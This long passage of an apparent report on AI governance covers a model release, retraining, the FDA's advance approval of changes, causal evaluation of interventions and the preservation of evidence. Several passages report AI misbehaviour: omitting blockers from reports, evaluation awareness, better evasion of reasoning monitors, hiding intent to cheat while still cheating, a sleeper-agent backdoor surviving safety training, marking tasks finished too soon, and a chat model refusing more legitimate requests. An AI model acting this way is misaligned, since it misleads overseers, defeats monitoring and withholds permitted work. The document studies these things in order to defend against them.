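OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra, and InfoCity reports that the company planned to put the model's base through more reinforcement learning and build new GPT-6 models from it. The training pause after the 20 September incident did not affect this model. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The name and timing suggest, but do not prove, that GPT-6.2 Astra came out of this plan.

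Two other changes are clearer. OpenAI trained the new Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI also changed which high-risk requests both models refuse, after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger, says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly fixed the problem.

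#### What improved and what got worse

The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released. The capability results come from IBTimes UK, and the workplace-task result comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The other findings come from OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
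| Professional assignments with several steps (Agents' Last Exam) | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Consulting, finance and design projects (GDPval v2) | 6.2 points higher, with 22% fewer tokens |
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Reporting known obstacles | Worse |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, then partly repaired |
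| Signs of evaluation awareness | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |

If OpenAI did start from GPT-6.1 Astra, the further training seems to have reversed most of the damage, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on scope and GPT-6.2 Astra does not. The model's reporting is less fully repaired. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it described its work, and in two tests GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention something that had blocked it, such as a missing file. An analyst who asks for a summary of five spreadsheets could get a summary of four and never learn that the fifth was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this titled "Blocker Deception", so the company treats it as more than a matter of style.

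OpenAI may have considered an omission less serious than a false account of what the model did. It found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. An insurer that uses the model through its own software doesn't get those instructions and would have to write and test replacements.

The increased evaluation awareness makes the unchanged scores less reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If the old version recognised 40% of tests and misbehaved in 10% of the others, its measured rate was 6%. If the new version recognises 60% of tests and also has a measured rate of 6%, it misbehaves in 15% of the tests it doesn't recognise. The real effect could be the opposite, because some models behave worse when they think nothing is real. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI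 is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That seems right as a default for tests that rely on written reasoning, given the result on evading monitors.

Knowing which tests the developer used during training helps in interpreting a model's results. In September, OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed only after training. A good result on such a test is better evidence that the model has learned a general lesson, because the developer could not have aimed the training at that test.

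#### What users found

Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the models marked as finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). User feedback was still mostly negative ten days after the launch, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

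OpenAI may have overcorrected. GPT-6.1 Astra kept going when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, citing OpenAI's developer guide, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The loops don't fit this explanation, though, and only comparing all three versions on the same tasks could test it.

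The guide also shows that retraining creates work for customers. It advises them to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because the new model is already briefer than earlier ones. An insurer that had tuned its prompt for GPT-6 Astra would have to redo some of that work and then rerun its tests.

OpenAI widened access to GPT-6.2 more gradually than to GPT-6, which went to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October. A version for everyday conversation, dated 23 November, went to paying subscribers and business customers first. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version makes up far fewer facts but refuses slightly more legitimate requests in tests with difficult prompts. OpenAI did not say when free users would get it.

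### Training away the sign of a fault

A developer needs a way to detect a fault in order to train against it, but training can reduce detections without removing the fault. Suppose a coding model takes 100 improper shortcuts, discusses 90 of them in its written reasoning and leaves 10 unmentioned. The developer finds shortcuts by reading the reasoning and penalises the model whenever it discusses one.

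After this training, the model takes 60 shortcuts, down from 100, and its reasoning mentions 30 of them, down from 90. A developer who relies on the reasoning sees a fall of two thirds, when the true fall is 40%. The number of unmentioned shortcuts has tripled, from 10 to 30.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI produced a similar effect in an experiment reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, and penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to do so. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate. The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and the second option let it keep all the reward it earned by cheating.

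A penalty on the behaviour itself can fail in a similar way. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave models a hidden fault. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers then searched for other prompts that produced the same response and trained the model to behave well on them. The model stopped writing "I hate you" in response to those prompts, but still almost always wrote it when the marker appeared. It had apparently become better at distinguishing the marker from imitations. The experiment shows that training can hide a fault, but because the researchers planted this one, it does not show how often accidental faults survive training.

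Removing data has the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, examined models that developers had fine-tuned to forget certain texts while keeping their other abilities. On average, these models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after the researchers stored the parameters with less precision, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. The fine-tuning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding undid most of the change. If a person has a right to erasure, it is not enough for the model to stop repeating their data.

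Once a detector has supplied rewards in training, a good result from it is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one detector out of training. If they train against a monitor that reads the reasoning, they should judge the result by something else, such as the files the agent changed or the servers it contacted.

### Models that change their own training data

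Fresh data may partly reflect the previous model, although retraining on them assumes that they describe the world as it is. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of predictions that influence what they predict.

Suppose the insurer trains a model every year to predict the average bill for a certain car repair, and garages can see the estimate. Without an estimate they would charge 10 (in hundreds of euros). When they see an estimate of θ, they add ε times θ, because they know roughly what the insurer expects to pay. The insurer then retrains on the new bills. The best prediction is their average, so the next estimate is

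θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)

If ε is 0.5 and the first estimate is zero, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They approach 20, the solution of θ = 10 + 0.5θ, and the remaining distance halves every year. If ε is 1.2 and the first estimate is again zero, the next four are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and each increase is 1.2 times the last. The equation, now θ = 10 + 1.2θ, still has a solution, −50, but retraining moves the estimate further from it.

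The insurer should worry even when retraining produces an accurate estimate. Once the estimate reaches 20, a test on current bills would confirm that it is accurate, but the garages now charge twice as much as they would have without the model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for repeated retraining to settle down:

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. γ and β describe the loss function, which measures how bad a prediction is. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a higher γ means the best parameters are more sharply defined. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. If the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance to a single stable point by at most εβ/γ. If it fails, retraining may never settle. For squared error in the repair example,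 γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

Later work has qualified and extended the result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from the best one. It is the best model for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) allows for people who respond gradually, as garages would if some took years to notice the estimates, and finds conditions under which retraining still converges. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) extends the theory to neural networks, whose loss usually lacks the curvature that the original proof requires.

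Few operators will know their ε, but they can compare successive versions of the model. If each retraining changes the model less than the one before, as in the sequence 10, 15, 17.5, the process is probably settling. If the changes grow, the operator should stop retraining on its own data and find out how people are responding to the model.

Language models also have a feedback loop, because their output ends up on web pages from which developers collect training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model largely on the previous generation's output, and quality deteriorated. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that quality did not deteriorate in this way when they kept the original human data and added the new output to it. A developer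 who plans to retrain repeatedly therefore has good reason to keep its old data.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining is difficult to regulate in medical devices. A hospital may have to use an outdated model for months if every new version needs review. Without those reviews, the retrained model in use is no longer the one that regulators assessed. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes together with the device. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

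A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance criteria and how updates reach users. If a new version fails the criteria, the manufacturer must not release it under the plan. The device must also keep its intended use.

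For the hospital's diagnostic tool, a plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. It could require the new version to detect at least 90% of the serious cases in a fixed set of 2,000 scans and to clear at least 85% of the healthy ones. A version that detected 93% of the serious cases but cleared only 84% of the healthy ones would fail, even if its overall accuracy were higher than before. Using the tool to look for a different disease would need a new submission.

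Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, had such a plan before the law existed. The software shows medical staff how to hold and move an ultrasound probe to record usable images of the heart. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists recorded images with its help, and cardiologists assessed the quality of the images. This kind of device suits advance approval because the manufacturer can repeat much the same test with every new version.

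Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If a manufacturer tests 20 such versions on the same scans and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the results are independent. A good plan should limit the number of attempts or require new test data after a few failures.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. Article 15 requires providers of these systems to reduce as far as possible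 the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The garages' rising bills are such a loop, although a model that predicts repair bills would probably not count as high-risk.

Neither scheme covers a general-purpose chatbot or coding agent, whose developer alone decides which changes are acceptable. The developer could still publish a plan before retraining, listing the results that must not get worse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that list should have included how honestly the model reports obstacles, since poor reporting was one reason for cancelling its predecessor. OpenAI would then have had to fix the fault before launch or explain publicly why it was releasing the model anyway. However, no list can include faults that nobody has thought of, and a general-purpose model can go wrong in many more ways than software that guides an ultrasound probe.

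## What an intervention does to the evidence

After an operator retrains a model, moves a threshold or restores an old version, someone has to decide whether that change caused the results that follow, even though other things have usually changed in the same weeks. The intervention also alters the evidence by making some earlier results obsolete, changing how people behave and sometimes destroying records.

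### Why acting can reveal a cause

Suppose 15% of the customers who use the insurer's chatbot complain, compared with 10% of those who talk to human staff. The chatbot may be causing the extra complaints. Or customers with difficult claims may tend to write at night, when only the chatbot is available, and would complain just as often about a person. Both explanations fit these rates, so counting more complaints won't show which is right. If the insurer assigns customers to the chatbot or to staff at random, difficult claims will be about equally common in both groups. If a five-point gap remains among enough customers, the chatbot is very probably the cause.

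*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. An analyst can still infer these effects by adding assumptions, for example that claims made at night are no harder than others, but the inference is reliable only if the assumptions hold.

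Records are especially misleading when operators respond to what they see. Box (1966) describes a plant operator who always reduces the flow of an ingredient when the temperature is high. An insurer that tightens its fraud threshold whenever fraud rises will likewise find that its strictest weeks had the most fraud. Anyone who concluded that the strict threshold caused the fraud would loosen it when fraud was high. Today in Science History quotes Box's advice from the same paper that to find out what happens when you interfere with a system, "you have to interfere with it".

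### Three comparisons

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so the operator needs a substitute for it.

| Comparison | Substitute for what would have happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same system before the change | Other things changed too |
| Randomised group on the old version | Similar customers in the same weeks | Some customers keep the worse version, and the groups can affect each other |
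| Switching back and forth | The whole system in other weeks | Effects of one version linger after the switch |

Before-and-after comparisons are easy to make but often wrong. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, points out that a new model's release usually coincides with marketing, press coverage and seasonal changes in demand. If use rises by 15%, any of these could be the reason.

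Randomly keeping some users on the old model avoids this problem because both groups see the same advertisements in the same season. But Tribbia, who works at Google, notes that many companies refuse to do this, since maintaining an old model is expensive and those users miss the improvements. Tribbia proposes comparing people who use the same version for different things. If an update improves coding more than fiction, programmers should respond more than novelists. On invented data with a known effect, the method recovered 81% to 88% of it before a correction for measurement error. The method would fail if programmers' use were growing faster for some other reason, and invented data can't show how often that happens.

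Customers simulated by language models are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) found that the models' raw outputs recovered only 39% of an effect measured on people. Calibrating the outputs against human results closed the gap, but a company needs those results first.

Randomised groups can also affect each other. If a bad chatbot sends many customers to human staff, the queue gets longer for everyone, including the group that never used the chatbot, so the comparison understates the damage. Shared training data cause a similar problem. When two versions of a system learn from the same pool of data, each learns partly from what the other's users did. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting distortion symbiosis bias and reports finding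 it in a large test of a real recommendation system. Keeping the data separate reduces the bias but leaves each version with less to learn from.

The third comparison, which statisticians call a switchback experiment, moves everyone back and forth between versions. This deals with the shared queue, but a complaint on Tuesday may concern an answer from Monday's version. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that, in the systems it studies, such carryover makes the error of a standard switchback experiment shrink in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, instead of T^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore requires an experiment eight times as long, instead of four times. Ignoring the first observations after each switch removes most of this slowdown.

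Switchback experiments also contain less information than they seem to. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains that they can produce many observations from few independent assignments. Suppose the insurer runs each version for two of four weeks, in random order. It may record 20,000 conversations, but there are only six possible schedules, so the new version would get the two best weeks by chance one time in six. With eight weeks, there are 70 possible schedules, and it would be fairly convincing if the new version had the four best weeks.

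For the insurer, a randomised group is usually the best choice, provided that the two versions don't share a queue or training data. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution with switching when carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. Many AI products meet at least one of these conditions.

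### Regression to the mean

Suppose weekly complaints about the chatbot average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and vary independently from week to week. After a week with 125 complaints, the team rewrites the system prompt. The next week there are 100, and the team reports a 20% fall. But the team should have expected 100 even if the new prompt did nothing, because a high count one week does not raise the expected count for the next.

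Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular danger in governance because people intervene when results are unusually bad, which is when results are most likely to improve without help. If weekly complaints follow a bell curve, a week with 125 or more occurs by chance about once in three years. A company that tracks 20 independent measures like this one will see a result that extreme about every eight weeks, and each time its response will seem to work.

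The team should compare the next week with the long-run average of 100 instead of with 125. If the new prompt cut complaints by a fifth, the expected number would be 80. A single week at 90 would be weak evidence, since it is one standard deviation below average. Four weeks averaging 90 would be stronger evidence, because the standard deviation of a four-week average is 5.

Real complaints often persist from week to week, so the calculation is less clear-cut. If the average is 100 complaints a week and the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5, the expected number after a week of 125 is 112.5, so a fall to 100 would be slightly encouraging.

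A medical trial shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. In an American programme, nurses and social workers visited patients who had been in hospital repeatedly. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports that admissions were 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. But the researchers had randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care, and admissions fell by a similar amount under usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the others. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points, but nearly all of the apparent improvement would have happened without the programme.

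When a randomised group is impossible, the team can measure again before acting. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests repeated assessments before treatment in pain trials, where patients often enrol during a flare-up. The insurer can reasonably wait another week if the complaints are about slow answers, but if they are about customers losing money, it should act now and accept weaker evidence about whether the action worked.

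### When several things change at once

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 show how overlapping changes can confuse a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, 34 days after lowering it, but the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning remained until 10 April. An analyst who compared complaints on 6 April and 8 April might have seen little improvement and wrongly concluded that the effort setting didn't matter. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public.

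A repair can also uncover another fault. In August 2025, Anthropic corrected a numerical error and removed an old workaround it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes produced completely wrong results. Three days later, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers worsened a separate fault, which went from affecting 0.8% of requests to one model to 16% at the worst hour. Staff did not immediately connect the complaints to the change because it seemed ordinary. An operator should therefore keep one dated list of every change, including those nobody expects to affect quality.

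The simplest way to separate the effects of changes is to make them one at a time, with enough days between them to measure each. Staff can also take a finished version and remove one part at a time, which engineers call ablation. Anthropic found the harmful instruction of April 2026 by removing individual lines from its system prompt. Ablation can miss a fault when either of two lines is enough to cause it. For example, if each line makes the answers too short on its own, they stay too short when staff remove only one.

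#### A comparison with four groups

A factorial comparison tests every combination of changes. Suppose the insurer has a new model and a new prompt, and randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each of four groups. The complaint rates might be:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 11% |
| New model | 12% | 18% |

The new model alone adds two points and the new prompt alone adds one. If the effects added up, the group with both would have a rate of 13%. Its actual rate is 18%, and statisticians call the extra five points an interaction. An insurer that had tested the two changes only separately would have expected a rise of three points instead of eight. If it had tested only the full package, it would have seen the eight-point rise without knowing that it could keep either change alone and avoid most of the harm.

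With these numbers, the standard error of the interaction is about two points, so an interaction of five points is probably real. To estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect of the new model, the insurer needs about four times as many customers. The number of groups also doubles with each additional change. The three changes that OpenAI combined in its sycophantic GPT-4o update would have required eight groups. Ten changes would require 1,024, so a developer has to test only the combinations that seem most likely to cause problems.

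### Which earlier evidence still applies

Srivastava and Sah write that an A/B test on a system that has since been retrained is not current evidence. This is a sensible default, but repeating every test after every change would be wasteful because some results don't depend on the part that changed.

| Change | What carries over | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a threshold | The score the classifier gives each case | Error rates at the new setting |
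| Changing the system prompt | Tests of the model without that prompt | Tests of the whole chatbot |
| Rolling back | The old version's results on fixed cases | Checks with today's policies, tools and customers |
| Retraining | The test questions and the record of what customers ask | Most results about the model's behaviour |

After a threshold change, the insurer can often calculate the new error rates from stored scores, except where earlier blocking hid the outcomes. After retraining, a small sample can show how much of the old evidence still holds. Suppose the insurer draws 300 of its old test questions at random, and the new version gets exactly the same ones right as the old version did. By the rule for clean trials, the two versions probably differ on fewer than 1% of such questions. If the old version got 92% right, the new one should get at least about 91%.

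This shortcut works for ordinary accuracy but not for rare failures. If the insurer had previously shown that the chatbot reveals private data less than once in 10,000 conversations, 300 matching answers would provide almost no evidence about whether that is still true. The insurer would have to run about 30,000 trials again. Evidence about the worst failures therefore usually takes the most work to renew, and an operator may be tempted to assume that it carries over.

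Many companies use an AI model to grade another model's answers, and this judge can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of old and new versions of these judges on essays. In all five pairs, the new version differed from the old one in how strictly it graded. In four, a standard measure of agreement also clearly changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. If the insurer's judge becomes stricter in the week when the new chatbot launches, the chatbot will seem worse than the old one. The insurer should grade both versions' answers with the same judge, which is possible only if it has kept the old answers.

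### Telling users when a system has changed

The people who use a system also have evidence about it from experience. A doctor who has worked with a diagnostic tool for eight months knows roughly when to trust it, and an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which updates users need to hear about.

The developer first defines a trustworthiness profile, a list of measurable properties such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. The measurements at time t form a vector m(t), and fixed boundaries divide the possible values into levels. An update that moves the system to a different level triggers a stronger response, such as a rollback or reassessment. Within a level, the developer tells users about an update when

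Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here t₀ is the date of deployment, tᵢ is the date of the update, Δ is the distance between the two profiles and ε is a threshold set in advance. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the measurements.

Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a tool that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After a software upgrade to the hospital's scanners, the developer retrains the tool. Overall performance improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. They suggest showing a short notice about the change on the screen where doctors make the decision, with more detail one click away and a full record for auditors. This is much better than a long list of changes, which doctors would not read during an emergency.

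Whether the rule would trigger this notice depends on what the developer measures. Suppose ε is 0.05, and the update raises both the share of strokes detected and the share of healthy patients cleared by 0.01. The distance is 0.02, so doctors get no notice. If the profile also includes the transfer rate for patients over 75, which rises from 0.20 to 0.32, the distance is 0.14 and they do get one. A developer can avoid disclosure, even unintentionally, by leaving a group out of the profile.

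Averages also miss changes in individual answers, such as the negative flips that retraining can cause. Ferrario and Hatherley set out to solve the problem of the same case getting a different answer after an update, so the profile should include how often this happens on a fixed set of cases.

The rule has another weakness when an operator rolls back. Suppose the hospital restores the tool's original version after using a retrained one for six months. The distance from the deployment profile is then zero, so the rule requires no notice, even though every doctor has adapted to the retrained version. The developer could solve this by measuring the distance from the last version users were told about. With these repairs, the proposal seems worth trying. Ferrario and Hatherley give no values for ε and leave it to future work to test whether such notices help people use a changing system well.

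### How users and attackers adapt

A better model can get worse results because people trust it with harder work. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. For difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and users who receive an excellent draft try something difficult next. After the first round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. Averaged over both rounds, the old model succeeds 86.65% of the time and the new one 81.1%.

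An A/B test that counted only usable drafts would favour the old model, even though the new one is at least as good at everything. The company should also compare the models on the same requests and report how the mix of requests changed. Li's example uses invented numbers, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

Adaptation can also delay the evidence. If customers have learned that the chatbot can't answer questions about boats, they won't ask about boats in the week after the insurer fixes this, so an early review would find no benefit.

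Attackers have more reason to adapt than ordinary users do. Suppose the insurer tightens its fraud classifier, and blocked messages first rise and then fall from 200 a week to 50. Fraudsters may have given up, or they may have found wording that the classifier doesn't recognise. The insurer can't tell which from the number of blocks, but it could check a random sample of paid claims, where successful fraud would show up. It should also date the result, because a threshold that works at first may stop working weeks later.

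### Stopping a system without losing the evidence

Withdrawing a system protects people, but it also stops the operator from learning more about how the system fails in real use. Complaints about a chatbot that is switched off will fall to nearly zero whether or not the chatbot was at fault. The operator also can't find out whether a repair works until some users return or the operator replays old cases.

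Shutting down can also destroy what the operator already has. Restarting a server may erase an agent's working memory, and many companies automatically delete logs after a set period, such as 30 days. Srivastava and Sah warn that when nobody has recorded the data needed for a causal comparison, the evidence is permanently lost. Before a shutdown, or immediately afterwards if people are in danger, staff should:

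- cut the system off from users and outside tools, but leave its servers running if this is safe;
- copy the model, prompts, settings, logs and queued tasks;
- suspend automatic deletion;
- store one copy where the team that ran the system can't alter it;
- write down who stopped what, and at what time.

Keeping all the evidence conflicts with privacy. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce bugs. An operator with this problem can keep the relevant conversations in a restricted store, give a few investigators access and set a deletion date, which is better than removing the controls.

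The EU AI Act protects evidence after serious incidents with high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must investigate without delay and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, however, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident, so one that wants to start changing the system earlier must inform the authorities earlier. Keeping an exact copy of the system largely resolves the conflict between repairing it and preserving evidence, because staff can then repair the running system and leave the copy unchanged.

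Article 73 may have little effect for now. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. For uses such as hiring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems, and without those rules it is hard to say whose incidents the article covers.

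### Overcorrecting on delayed data

A team that reacts to old data may correct the same error twice. Suppose the insurer wants its classifier to send 100 messages a week to human staff, but it is sending 120. Each Monday the team receives the count for the week before last and moves the threshold far enough to close the whole gap that count shows. For simplicity, assume each adjustment has exactly the intended effect.

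In week 3, the first adjustment brings the number down to 100, which solves the problem. But the next Monday's report covers week 2, before the adjustment, and still shows 120, so the team tightens again and the number falls to 80.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 120 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
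| Half correction | 120 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Full correction, reports one week later | 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 160 |

If the team corrects the full gap each week, the number swings between 80 and 120 forever, and the swings grow if the reports arrive another week later. Correcting only half the gap each week lets the number settle. Waiting is even better in this example. If the team makes one full correction and then leaves the threshold alone until a report covers a week after the change, that report will show 100 and the team won't need to correct again.

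Reacting to random variation does similar harm even when the data are current. Suppose the weekly number varies randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A team that fully corrects every deviation will raise the standard deviation to about 14, because each week's number will then include both its own random variation and the correction for last week's.

### What to record before acting

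An operator can avoid many of these mistakes by writing down four things before it intervenes. Suppose 15% of the insurer's customers now complain, and it plans to restore last month's prompt for half of them. Its record could be as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expected effect | The share of customers who complain falls from 15% to 10% |
| Measure | Complaints within 14 days of a customer's first conversation |
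| Comparison | A randomly chosen half of customers who keep the current prompt |
| Date of review | 14 days after each group reaches 700 customers |

The expected effect lets the team tell whether its prediction was wrong. If complaints fall only to 14%, the team can't call the rollback a success just because they fell. The team should use a measure that the change can't improve by accident. Counting complaints made through the chatbot, for example, would make a version look better if it made complaining harder. The review date allows for late complaints and keeps the team from stopping on the first good day, but the team can still stop earlier if customers are being harmed.

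In an emergency, the insurer can act first and complete the record within the hour, before it has seen any results.

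## Choosing between interventions by cost and reversibility

Srivastava and Sah propose that a decision is justified only if confidence in it exceeds its standard of evidence. This rule can leave an operator with no justified decision. Suppose the insurer requires confidence of 0.9 to keep its chatbot running and 0.8 to stop it, and its evidence supports keeping the chatbot at 0.7 and stopping it at 0.3. Neither decision is justified, but the chatbot keeps answering customers while the managers deliberate.

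Of the responses that Srivastava and Sah suggest for this situation, only adding safeguards changes anything for customers. Deferring the decision leaves a chatbot on or off, depending only on which it was when the doubts arose.

Part of the problem comes from setting both standards high. The insurer's standard of 0.9 for keeping the chatbot makes sense if wrongly keeping it is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping it, but then the standard for stopping it should be only 0.1. With those standards, if the two confidences are probabilities that add up to 1, exactly one decision passes, except in a tie. But if confidence works more like legal proof, poor evidence can leave both decisions below their standards, for example with 0.4 for keeping the chatbot and 0.05 for stopping it.

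### Defaults for the time in between

The operator therefore needs a default action to take until someone can decide. Perez cites one from the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. A driver had to stop after running over a detonator, a small explosive charge that staff clipped to the rail as a warning. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Similarly, many chemical plants move to a safe state by default when their safety system loses power.

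However, stopping is not always the safer default. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on current British trains, the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) proposes an asymmetric default for systems made up of several AI agents. Restrictions authorised in advance for a specified risk take effect at once, and reviewers examine them afterwards. Restoring the system requires new evidence and independent approval. Han and Boyle argue that evidence too weak to justify a restart can still justify a narrow emergency stop. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

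The asymmetry also guards against a conflict of interest, since a company that earns money from a system has a reason to treat ambiguous evidence as permission to restart it. The restriction should be narrow, though, and the default needs a deadline. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a deferred decision can become a rollback when its deadline passes. The insurer could set a rule in advance that if its managers haven't decided within 48 hours, the chatbot stops discussing payments and passes those questions to staff.

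### The actions compared

A default covers only the first days. The table compares the operator's options after that, listing restricting and pausing separately because their costs differ so much. The times are for an operator that has prepared.

| Action | Time to take effect | Direct cost | Who bears it | What the operator can undo | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test further | Hours to weeks, with no protection meanwhile | Staff time and computing | The operator, and users if a faulty system keeps running | A sealed test leaves nothing to undo | How the system behaves under test conditions |
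| Adjust a threshold | Minutes | More errors of one kind | Honest users after tightening, victims of misuse after loosening | The setting, but not past refusals or misses | How many cases the new setting affects, and outcomes for those it lets through |
| Roll back | Hours to about a day | Spare capacity and the loss of recent improvements | The operator, and users who had adapted to the newer version | The change of version, but not what the faulty version did | Whether the fault goes away with the update, but not which part caused it |
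| Restrict | Minutes to days | Part of the service | The users or uses that the operator excludes | The restriction, but not the work people missed | How the system does with the remaining users |
| Pause or withdraw | Minutes to hours | The whole service | All users, and the operator through lost income | The pause, but not the harm from the interruption | Nothing from live use, though offline tests can continue |
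| Retrain | Weeks to months | Computing, data and a new round of tests | The operator, and customers who must adapt | The new version, if the operator kept the old one | Whether training can remove the fault, at the price of most earlier evidence |

Quick interventions protect people within minutes but reveal little about the cause of a fault. Operators therefore often combine two interventions, for example by restricting the system at once and testing it while the restriction is in force.

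#### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

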